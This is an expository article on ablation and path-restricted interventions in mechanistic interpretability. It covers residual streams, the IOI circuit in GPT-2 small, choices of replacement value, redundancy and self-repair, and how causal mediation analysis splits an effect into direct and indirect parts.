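# Full Ablation and Path-Restricted Interventions in Neural Networks

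## Components, paths and interventions in a neural network

Full ablation and path-restricted interventions are experiments inside a trained neural network. In a full ablation, the experimenter replaces the output of one part of the network with another value and records how the network's answer changes. In a path-restricted intervention, only some of the parts that use that output receive the new value, while the rest still receive the original. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but the same operations apply to recurrent networks, which take their input step by step and carry a memory forward.

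A large drop in performance after full ablation shows that a behaviour depends on the ablated part, but not which path the effect takes. The part may contribute the answer directly to the output, or it may supply something that a later part needs. Distinguishing these cases requires a description of the network that includes the paths between its parts.

### The network as a causal graph

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Each intermediate quantity is a function of earlier ones, so the run has the form of a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. Y is a parent of X if changing only Y changes X for at least one setting of the other variables. Drawing an arrow from each parent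 to each of its children turns the model into a graph. If no chain of arrows leads back to its own start, the graph is acyclic and the model has exactly one solution for each input.

The simplest intervention replaces the mechanism of one variable with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms alone, so that all downstream variables are computed from the new value. This is an idealisation in most sciences, but in a neural network the experimenter can measure and set every value exactly. Geiger and colleagues contrast this advantage with the study of weather, brains and economies.

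A component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can change on its own. Researchers choose which components to treat as nodes in a graph of the network. Most studies use attention heads and MLP layers (both explained below), though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that some recent work uses single neurons or learned features. An edge runs from one component to another if the first component's output can enter the second's input, and a path is a chain of edges. A circuit is a small subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

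### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. At every token position the model then keeps a running sum. The sum starts as the embedding, and each component adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream and described components as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, terms that have since become standard. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each, the stream at each position is a vector of 768 numbers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out what a layer receives at one position:

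x = token embedding + position embedding + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ

Each Δ is the output of one component in an earlier layer. The equation is exact, and the stream itself does not process the sum.

Each layer of GPT-2 small consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream by three matrices to produce a query at the current position and a key and a value at every position up to and including the current one. The head takes the dot product of its query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing its query or its keys, which determine where the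 head attends, or its values, which determine what information the head moves.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and has a single input. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and a second linear map. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them receives another's output. In an experiment on two heads in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) excludes two other heads in that layer from the analysis because the intervention cannot affect them.

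The output layer, like the layers before it, takes the summed stream as its input. The model normalises this vector, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

A similar normalisation step comes before every attention and MLP layer. Its scale factor depends on the whole stream, so a change in one component's output slightly alters how much every other output counts. Circuit studies usually treat the normalisation as part of the component that reads from the stream. This keeps the graph exact, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, but the link between a component that writes to the stream and one that reads from it is then linear only up to a rescaling that varies with the input.

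### One output, many readers

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) draws an edge from a to f and another from b to f wherever the network computes something of the form f(a + b). Since the residual stream at each layer is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, each component has an edge to every component in later layers and to the output.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked out what this means for image classifiers with the same additive design. Take a network of two blocks, f₁ and f₂, with input y₀:

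y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Four paths lead from input to output:

- input → output
- input → f₁ → output
- input → f₂ → output
- input → f₁ → f₂ → output

The output of f₁ appears twice in the last formula, once as its own term and once inside f₂, and these correspond to its two readers. Each path either goes through a block or skips it, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if each attention layer counts as one, which gives nearly 17 million paths even without separating the heads or token positions. There are far fewer edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 in a two-layer transformer, or 23 when the query and key computations have their own nodes.

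Veit and colleagues also deleted blocks one at a time from a trained network of 54 blocks. Deleting any of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect on performance, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. In a comparison network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another.

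The effects of the four paths above do not simply add up, even when the dependence between them is weak. Suppose y₀ is 1, f₁ outputs 2, and f₂ squares whatever it receives. Then f₂ returns (1 + 2)² = 9, although the two inputs separately would give 1 + 4 = 5. The remaining 4 depends on both paths. Tan and colleagues derive the general form for transformers. When two small changes m₁ and m₂ arrive at the same input, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately m₁ᵀQm₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured quantity with respect to that input. This term is zero if the computation from that input onwards is linear. Elhage and colleagues found that this linearity holds throughout a transformer without MLP layers if normalisation is left aside and every attention pattern is held fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the input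 tokens and split exactly into one term per path.

An edge in the graph marks only a possible connection. Wang used the weights of seven models to measure how closely the directions in which one component writes align with those in which another reads. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs had alignments far from chance, with some strongly aligned and others oriented away from each other. These measurements show which connections the weights permit, but finding out which ones the model uses on a particular input requires running it on that input.

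### Readout paths, state paths and recurrent networks

Two kinds of path lead from a component to the output. The readout path goes directly to the output layer. A state path is any path that passes through later components, later token positions or a recurrent state. In the two-block network, f₁ → output is the readout path of f₁, and f₁ → f₂ → output is a state path.

When a language model predicts the next token, the output layer reads the residual stream only at the last position. A head's output at an earlier position therefore has no readout path to that prediction and can affect it only through the keys and values of heads in later layers.

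A recurrent network is divided by time step. At step t, a block takes the new input xₜ and the previous state sₜ₋₁, produces an output oₜ, and updates the state to sₜ, which the block uses at step t + 1. The network can be drawn as a single block with an arrow back to itself, or as one copy of the block per time step, all sharing the same weights. The second drawing is an acyclic graph, like the transformer's.

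*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its three recurrent layers run three times for each move. After the last run, a small output network reads the final layer's hidden state and selects the move, and the recurrent layers read the same hidden state at the next step. Replacing that state everywhere it is read would disturb both the current move and later ones.

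The word "channel" has two meanings in this literature. Taufeeque and colleagues use it for a single hidden dimension. In their network, a state has 32 of these, each a grid with one number for each square of the board. Wang and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) use it for the query, key and value inputs of a head, which are three routes by which information arrives. Path-restricted interventions act on channels in this second sense. Zeroing a hidden dimension is a different operation because it removes that dimension for every component that reads it.

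### Clean runs, counterfactual runs and the logit difference

Most of these experiments compare two forward passes. The clean run is the pass on the input under study. The counterfactual run, which many papers call the corrupted run, is the pass on a contrasting input. The experimenter replaces values in the clean run with values from the counterfactual run, although averages or zeros can also be used. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the contrasting prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the comparison excludes whatever the model does the same way in both runs, such as preparing to name a place.

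The usual measure of the outcome is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

By the definition of softmax, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The logit difference also suits the additive stream because, once the final scale factor is fixed, it is a sum with one term for each component's output. Probabilities don't decompose this way because they are exponential in the logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also warns that they exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide effects elsewhere. However, the logit difference ignores every token other than the two it compares.

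### A standard case: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one small task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO), and the wrong answer used for comparison is "John", the subject (S). The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), can be solved simply by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

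The mean logit difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability for that name was only 49%, since other words can also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies a stricter criterion, scoring the model on the next token itself, and reports a lower success rate of 79.7%.

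Wang and colleagues used path patching, which sends counterfactual values only along chosen paths, to trace the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. They sorted those 26 into seven groups.

| Head group | Where it writes | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes its position, which marks the name as a repeat |
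| Induction | The second "John" | Produces the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and alters the queries of the name movers, so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Attends to names in the same way but lowers their logits |
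| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Takes over the copying of "Mary" when the name movers are ablated |

Name movers act on the answer mainly through their readout paths. The S-inhibition heads write at the same position, so they also have readout paths, but they contribute to the task through the name movers' queries, which is a state path. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads write at earlier positions and have only state paths. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers and counted a route from a head through MLP layers to the logits as direct, so their direct paths include more than the readout path defined above.

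Researchers have since studied the task in other models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) and the recurrent language model Mamba in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024). Other networks can do the task with a different circuit from the one in GPT-2 small. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in the random seed used in training. All six solve the task with at least 98.9% accuracy. In each model, He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from a donor prompt, made the answer follow the donor more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, that set contained three of the 144 heads. In each of the other five models,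 two heads were enough, and exactly one pair worked.

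## What full ablation shows and what it leaves open

### The procedure

To ablate a component fully, an experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the component's output before any other part reads it, and lets the network compute everything downstream from the new value. The experimenter repeats this over a set of inputs and compares the results with those of the intact network. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the comparison as

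Δ = P(ablated model) − P(full model)

where P is a measure of performance. They use the expected loss relative to the full model's own predictions, so a larger Δ means more damage. Other studies report the drop in accuracy or in logit difference.

Testing every component this way takes one evaluation per component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little.

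Researchers also use the word "ablation" for training a new model without a given part. Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, trained five variants of a small model that combines attention with a recurrent branch. The variant without attention reached a perplexity of 239, against 240 for one version of the full hybrid. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The study trained each variant only once and did not match their sizes, so the near-tie is weak evidence about the architecture. Still, a model trained without a part can learn to manage without it, which a finished model has no chance to do. Full ablation therefore measures how much a particular trained network depends on a component, which may be far more than the task requires.

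### Choosing the replacement value

A component's output has no natural "off" value, so every ablation has to replace it with some other value. The table lists four common choices. Its last column comes from Li and Janson, who ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, this column gives the damage from the best constant as a share of the damage from each other choice.

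| Replacement | Value written | What a large drop indicates | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The network needs the output, including any part that never varies | 11.1% |
| Mean | The component's average output over many inputs | The network needs the output to vary with the input | 33.0% |
| Resampled | The component's output on another, randomly drawn input | The network needs this input's value, or the other value misleads it | 17.7% |
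| Optimised constant | The constant that gives the lowest loss | No fixed value can stand in for the component | 100% |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. The first two rows differ because zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where zeroing neurons had a large effect but replacing their values with typical ones had almost none. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for their large effect under zero ablation and replaced their values at the last token position. Zeroing them reduced the model's margin for the correct letter by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it unchanged. Replacing the same 12 neurons'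 values with their means, or with their values from other capital questions, changed the margin by about 1% at most. The neurons had a median absolute activation of about 2.5 and typically deviated from their own means by only 0.12. The margin depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and the tests gave no evidence that they carried information specific to individual capitals such as Paris or Stockholm.

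Li and Janson separate the damage a replacement does by deleting information about the input from the damage it may do by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. A value from another prompt can make later components respond as if the input were that prompt. The value can also conflict with what the remaining components supply and produce activations unlike any in training. Their optimal ablation searches by gradient descent for the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do better than the true optimum, because a random value's expected damage is an average over constants, and that average can't be lower than the minimum. They therefore attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. On that definition, most of the typical zero-ablation effect in the table is spoofing, and so is nearly all of Yavuz's 27%. An engineer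 could fix Yavuz's neurons at their mean with almost no damage, but could not delete them without doing more.

Li and Janson also tested a counterfactual replacement, taken from the same IOI sentence with different names. Its ranking of components agreed best with that of optimal ablation (a rank correlation of 0.907) and worst with that of zero ablation (0.590). However, this method needs suitable prompt pairs for each task, and because the prompts are so similar, the replacement value may still carry useful information about the original. Mean ablation has a different weakness, shown by an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that Mueller (2024) cites in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. The joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, and their mean is the centre, which the pair never reaches on any input.

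The choice of replacement value matters even more when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. In such a test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases when the rest was set to zero and in 3% when it was replaced with resampled values. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the components that push against the predicted token, so that token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Comparisons between search methods also depend on the replacement value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that find important components well under counterfactual replacement do much less well under zero ablation.

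Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes little difference. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was the most important of 24 component groups for recalling facts, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt, although the size of the effect varied. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a model's weights instead of its outputs and found that replacing them with zero or the overall mean gave nearly the same results, because the mean weight was close to zero.

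### Removing one head from a pruned Llama

A single head can account for nearly all of a model's measured ability on a task. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (ICML 2025), Bick, Xing and Gu studied how models look up information in their own prompt. They mainly tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, in which the model answers with the letter A, B, C or D.

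Bick and colleagues began by removing layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers. Scores on factual knowledge tests declined steadily, while MMLU accuracy held up until they removed layer 17, when it fell sharply. They kept layers 0 to 17, then removed all the heads in layers 16 and 17 except one in each, which they named the gather head (layer 16) and the aggregate head (layer 17). Finally, they zeroed these two heads.

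| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU accuracy | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.32% | 39.09% |
| Aggregate only | 24.36% | 39.18% |
| Gather only | 25.59% | 39.21% |
| Neither | 25.56% | 39.21% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so losing either head leaves the pruned model with no measurable ability on MMLU. The stable knowledge scores suggest that the ablation did not break the model as a whole, but they are a limited check because pruning had already made the model weak on those tasks.

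Bick and colleagues explain the result as a two-step process. The gather head condenses each answer option into the newline token at its end. The aggregate head then attends from the end of the prompt to those newline tokens and picks out the right one. If so, the gather head acts through a state path, the keys and values of the aggregate head. The ablation alone cannot establish this, because it removes the gather head's output at every position, including the last one, where the output layer also reads it. A head that wrote the answer straight to the output could produce the same drop. A further experiment supports the two-step account. When Bick and colleagues allowed gather heads to attend only within each option and aggregate heads only to the options' final tokens, accuracy stayed at the level of the unmodified models.

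The table also shows that removing both heads does no more damage than removing one. The separate drops are 42 and 41 points, and the joint drop is 41. A two-step chain would behave this way, but so would any two indispensable components, because accuracy can hardly fall below chance. The pattern was different in the recurrent model Falcon-Mamba-7B, where the critical units were four "channels" (single hidden dimensions) in each of two layers. Removing the first group lowered the pruned model's accuracy from 52.26% to 35.91%, removing the second lowered it to 39.39%, and removing both lowered it to 24.98%. The separate drops of 16 and 13 points nearly add up to the joint drop of 27. In a strict chain, removing either group would have lowered accuracy by the full 27 points, so each group probably contributes something that does not depend on the other.

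Pruning also made the two Llama heads look more important than they are in the full model. Bick and colleagues gave the full Llama-3.1-8B a list of 20 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy was 85.6% with all heads active, 76% without the gather head, and 62% without the aggregate head. On MMLU, disabling ten retrieval heads in the full model reduced accuracy only from 68.1% to 61.9%, and disabling 20 reduced it to 38.1%.

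### Removing attention or recurrence from hybrid models

Hybrid language models combine attention with recurrent components, and ablation can test whether a trained hybrid uses both. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each component type in turn from two small hybrids. Six of Qwen3.5-0.8B's 24 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, a recurrent variant with a fixed-size state. Each of Falcon-H1-0.5B's 36 blocks runs attention in parallel with a state-space model (SSM), another recurrent component, and adds their outputs.

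The control removed the same number of randomly chosen layers or component paths. Any large ablation damages a model, and this control shows how much of the damage comes from the amount removed. The accuracies below are averages over five benchmarks. The intact models have accuracies of about 0.48 and 0.49, with perplexities of 7.6 and 5.6.

| Model | Part removed | Accuracy | Accuracy, random control | Perplexity | Perplexity, random control |
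|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear-attention layers | 0.202 | 0.199 | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 attention layers | 0.210 | 0.206 | 625 | 41,154 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All SSM paths | 0.198 | 0.203 | 295 | – |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All attention paths | 0.208 | – | 17.7 | – |

Removing either type of component lowers accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, but so does removing random layers. The accuracy figures therefore don't establish that both types are essential, and scores this low can't reveal differences between components. Perplexity has no such limit, and in both models removing the recurrent part raises it far more than removing attention does.

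One draw inflates the mean of the random control for the six attention layers. Of the five random draws, the one that included layer 0 reached a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged only 350. The resulting mean of 41,154 is 66 times the perplexity after removing attention, which makes the attention layers appear unusually dispensable. But layer 0 is a linear-attention layer, so it is not among the six. Removing attention did somewhat more damage than the four random draws that also spared layer 0. A matched control therefore has to match the layers' position in the network as well as their number.

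These results support the claim that both trained hybrids depend on their recurrent parts to predict text, but they leave open what those parts contribute. Skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its feed-forward sublayer (its MLP), so the effect can't be attributed to linear attention alone. In Falcon, the ablation removes only the SSM's output, but that output combines the processing of the current token with information carried forward from earlier ones. Losing either could explain the 53-fold rise in perplexity. The ablation also doesn't separate the SSM's direct effect on the output layer from its effect through later blocks. Removing the SSM from the first third of Falcon's blocks reduced MMLU accuracy from 0.568 to 0.255, while removing it from the last third reduced it only to 0.538. This is consistent with later blocks depending on earlier SSM outputs, although those outputs also remain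 in the stream that the output layer reads.

Bick and colleagues used a narrower ablation on another hybrid, Zamba2-7B. They zeroed nine attention heads at the last token position only, leaving the heads' outputs at earlier positions intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at 70%. MMLU accuracy therefore depends on what these heads output at the last position, but later layers and the output layer both read that output.

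### Five toy networks

Five networks small enough to calculate by hand show how little a full ablation can reveal about routes. Each network contains one component. Let r be what the component delivers to the readout, and s what it delivers to the state that later computation uses. Each value is 1 in the clean run and 0 when its route is ablated. A full ablation sets both to 0.

| Network | Output | Clean | Fully ablated | Drop |
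|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 2r | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| State only | 2s | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both needed | 2rs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Either sufficient | 2max(r, s) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cancelling | 2r − 2s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full ablation causes a drop of exactly 2 in each of the first four networks, so measuring the drop more precisely would not distinguish them. In the first, the component acts only through its readout path, as a name mover mostly does in the IOI circuit. In the second, it acts only through the state, which is how Bick and colleagues describe the gather head. The third network needs both routes, while either route is enough in the fourth. Cutting r and s separately would distinguish the four networks.

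In the cancelling network, the component has two strong effects on the output. One raises it by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who looked only at the full ablation would conclude that the component was irrelevant.

Mueller discusses a story from the philosopher Ned Hall that has the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder endangers the hiker by one route and protects them by another, because it prompts them to duck. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not always transitive. Mueller concludes that a search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the final output can miss components that produce the intermediate steps leading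 to it.

Mueller illustrates the gap with a circuit for continuing numbered lists that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this feature's activation instead of the model's output, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. But including every such local dependence soon makes the circuit too large to interpret.

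### Overdetermined causes

Redundancy between components can also produce a false null. In another of Hall's examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By the counterfactual test, neither throw caused the break, because the bottle would have shattered without that throw. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Similarly, suppose two separate components supply a and b, and the output is 2max(a, b). Ablating either one leaves the output at 2, and only ablating both reduces it to 0. The "either sufficient" network above does not have this problem because r and s come from the same component, so a full ablation removes both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise warns that a component may play a causal role even if behaviour does not degrade without it.

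In preemption, a related case, the second cause acts only if the first is missing. The known example in language models is self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin for the right name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations. Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when ablated alone, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them.

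It is less clear how often language models contain simultaneous overdetermination, as with the two rocks. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model. He expected parallel causes usually to add up, so that each would have a measurable effect of its own. A second experiment by Yavuz is consistent with that view. It used two-step questions, such as a Lion King riddle with the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer "Simba". Across three models, such a swap changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The logit margins were still close to additive. On average, a subset had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up its neurons' separate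 effects. A test that records only which answer wins can therefore make neurons look redundant when the logit difference would show that each contributes.

The direct remedy is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs. Removing a known circuit and searching again takes less computation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and found no strong, compact backup, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

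Mueller also recommends testing in the opposite direction, by activating a component in a run where it is normally inactive. If a and b both start at 0 in the network 2max(a, b), setting a to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2 and reveals the cause that single ablation missed. In the network 2ab, which needs both components, setting a to 1 has no effect while b stays at 0, but ablating a in the clean run lowers the output by 2. Mueller therefore suggests keeping a component if it passes either test.

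## Splitting an effect into direct, indirect and interaction parts

### Four runs instead of two

A full ablation compares two runs of the network, and separating the readout path from the state paths requires two more runs. Y(r, s) is the output when the output layer receives r from the component and later computation receives s. As in the toy networks, 1 stands for the clean value and 0 for the replacement.

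| Run | Output layer receives | Later computation receives | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1,1) | Clean value | Clean value | None |
| Y(0,1) | Replacement | Clean value | Readout-only cut |
| Y(1,0) | Clean value | Replacement | State-only cut |
| Y(0,0) | Replacement | Replacement | Full ablation |

Three differences between these runs give the total effect T, the direct effect D and the indirect effect S:

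T = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

D = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

S = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

Each is a loss relative to the clean run, so a positive value means that the cut lowers the output. Subtracting D and S from T leaves a remainder:

T − D − S = Y(0,1) + Y(1,0) − Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

The remainder is zero if cutting one route has the same effect whether or not the other route is intact. Otherwise the two routes interact, and the remainder measures the size of the interaction. The results for the five toy networks follow.

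| Network | Output | Y(1,1) | Y(0,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,0) | T | D | S | T − D − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 2r | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| State only | 2s | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 2rs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Either sufficient | 2max(r, s) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Cancelling | 2r − 2s | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

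The four networks with the same total effect each have a different pair of D and S. The cancelling network, which looked irrelevant under full ablation, has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −2.

### Overcounting and undercounting

When the output requires both routes, cutting either one alone removes the full effect. D and S then add up to 4, twice the total effect, because each counts the same loss. When either route is enough, cutting only one changes nothing, so D and S add up to 0 although the total effect is 2. In these two networks, it makes no sense to report what share of the effect is direct.

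An experimenter can also work in the opposite direction, starting from the full ablation and restoring one route at a time:

D₀ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

S₀ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

Cutting the two paths one after the other always gives an exact sum, T = D + S₀ = S + D₀, because the first cut goes from the clean run to a mixed run and the second goes from there to the full ablation. But each path's share depends on which is cut first. In the "both needed" network, cutting the readout path first assigns it the whole effect (D = 2, S₀ = 0), and cutting the state path first assigns the whole effect to the state (S = 2, D₀ = 0). Reporting the remainder separately avoids this arbitrary choice of order.

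The size of the remainder also depends on how the output is measured. In a transformer like GPT-2, r and s affect separate terms of the logit difference, so the remainder is exactly zero if the experimenter fixes the scale factor of the final normalisation.

Accuracy has a threshold, so it can show an interaction even when the routes' effects on the margin are additive. Suppose that each route adds 2 to the right answer's margin and the rest of the network contributes −1. The clean margin is 3, cutting one route leaves 1, and cutting both leaves −1, so the answer changes only when both are cut, as in the "either sufficient" network. If the rest of the network contributes −3 instead, the clean margin is 1 and cutting either route makes it negative, as in the "both needed" network. An interaction measured in accuracy may therefore depend more on how close the model was to changing its answer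 than on how its routes combine.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. An experimenter can measure a direct effect by holding the mediator constant and observing how the treatment still changes the outcome. Pearl (2001) observed in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that an indirect effect cannot be isolated by holding variables constant, because doing so cannot block a direct link from treatment to outcome.

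In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. One way to define the drug's direct effect is to fix the same aspirin dose for everyone, which gives a controlled direct effect. Pearl's natural direct effect instead keeps each patient's aspirin at the level that patient would take without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, the patient does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Let x* be the reference treatment, x the new treatment, and Z(x) the value that the mediator takes under x. Then

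natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

If the clean run is the reference and ablation is the new treatment, these are D and S with their signs reversed.

Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, although the treatment works. This case has the same structure as the "both needed" network, but it starts from the untreated state, so the separate effects add up to less than the total instead of more. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which is T = S₀ + D in the notation above. In a linear model, reversing a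 change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total.

A clinical trial can't measure natural effects without further assumptions. Finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated requires treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out that the study would have to test the same people twice, with and without the treatment. A trial with two groups gives only the average for each. Statisticians therefore rely on "cross-world" assumptions about how a person's responses under two incompatible treatments are related.

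An experimenter can repeat a neural network's run exactly. They can process a prompt once with the component intact and once with it ablated, save every intermediate value, and combine values from both in a third run. For example, the output layer can receive the component's ablated value while all components in between keep their outputs from the intact run. This corresponds to a patient taking the drug with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. No cross-world assumption is necessary, because the experimenter observes both worlds for the same prompt.

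### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Pearl extended the idea to any chosen set of paths. Take three variables that depend on a treatment x:

z = f(x)

w = g(z, x)

y = h(z, w)

To isolate the path x → z → w → y, replace the inputs that belong to other paths with their values under the reference treatment:

z = f(x)

w = g(z, x*)

y = h(z*, w)

The function for w now uses the new value of z, while the function for y uses the old value, z*. Pearl called this path switching, as opposed to fixing variables. Path patching does the same thing in a neural network.

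Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments on a population can determine such an effect. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at its level without AZT. We must then use the value pneumonia has with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value it has without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

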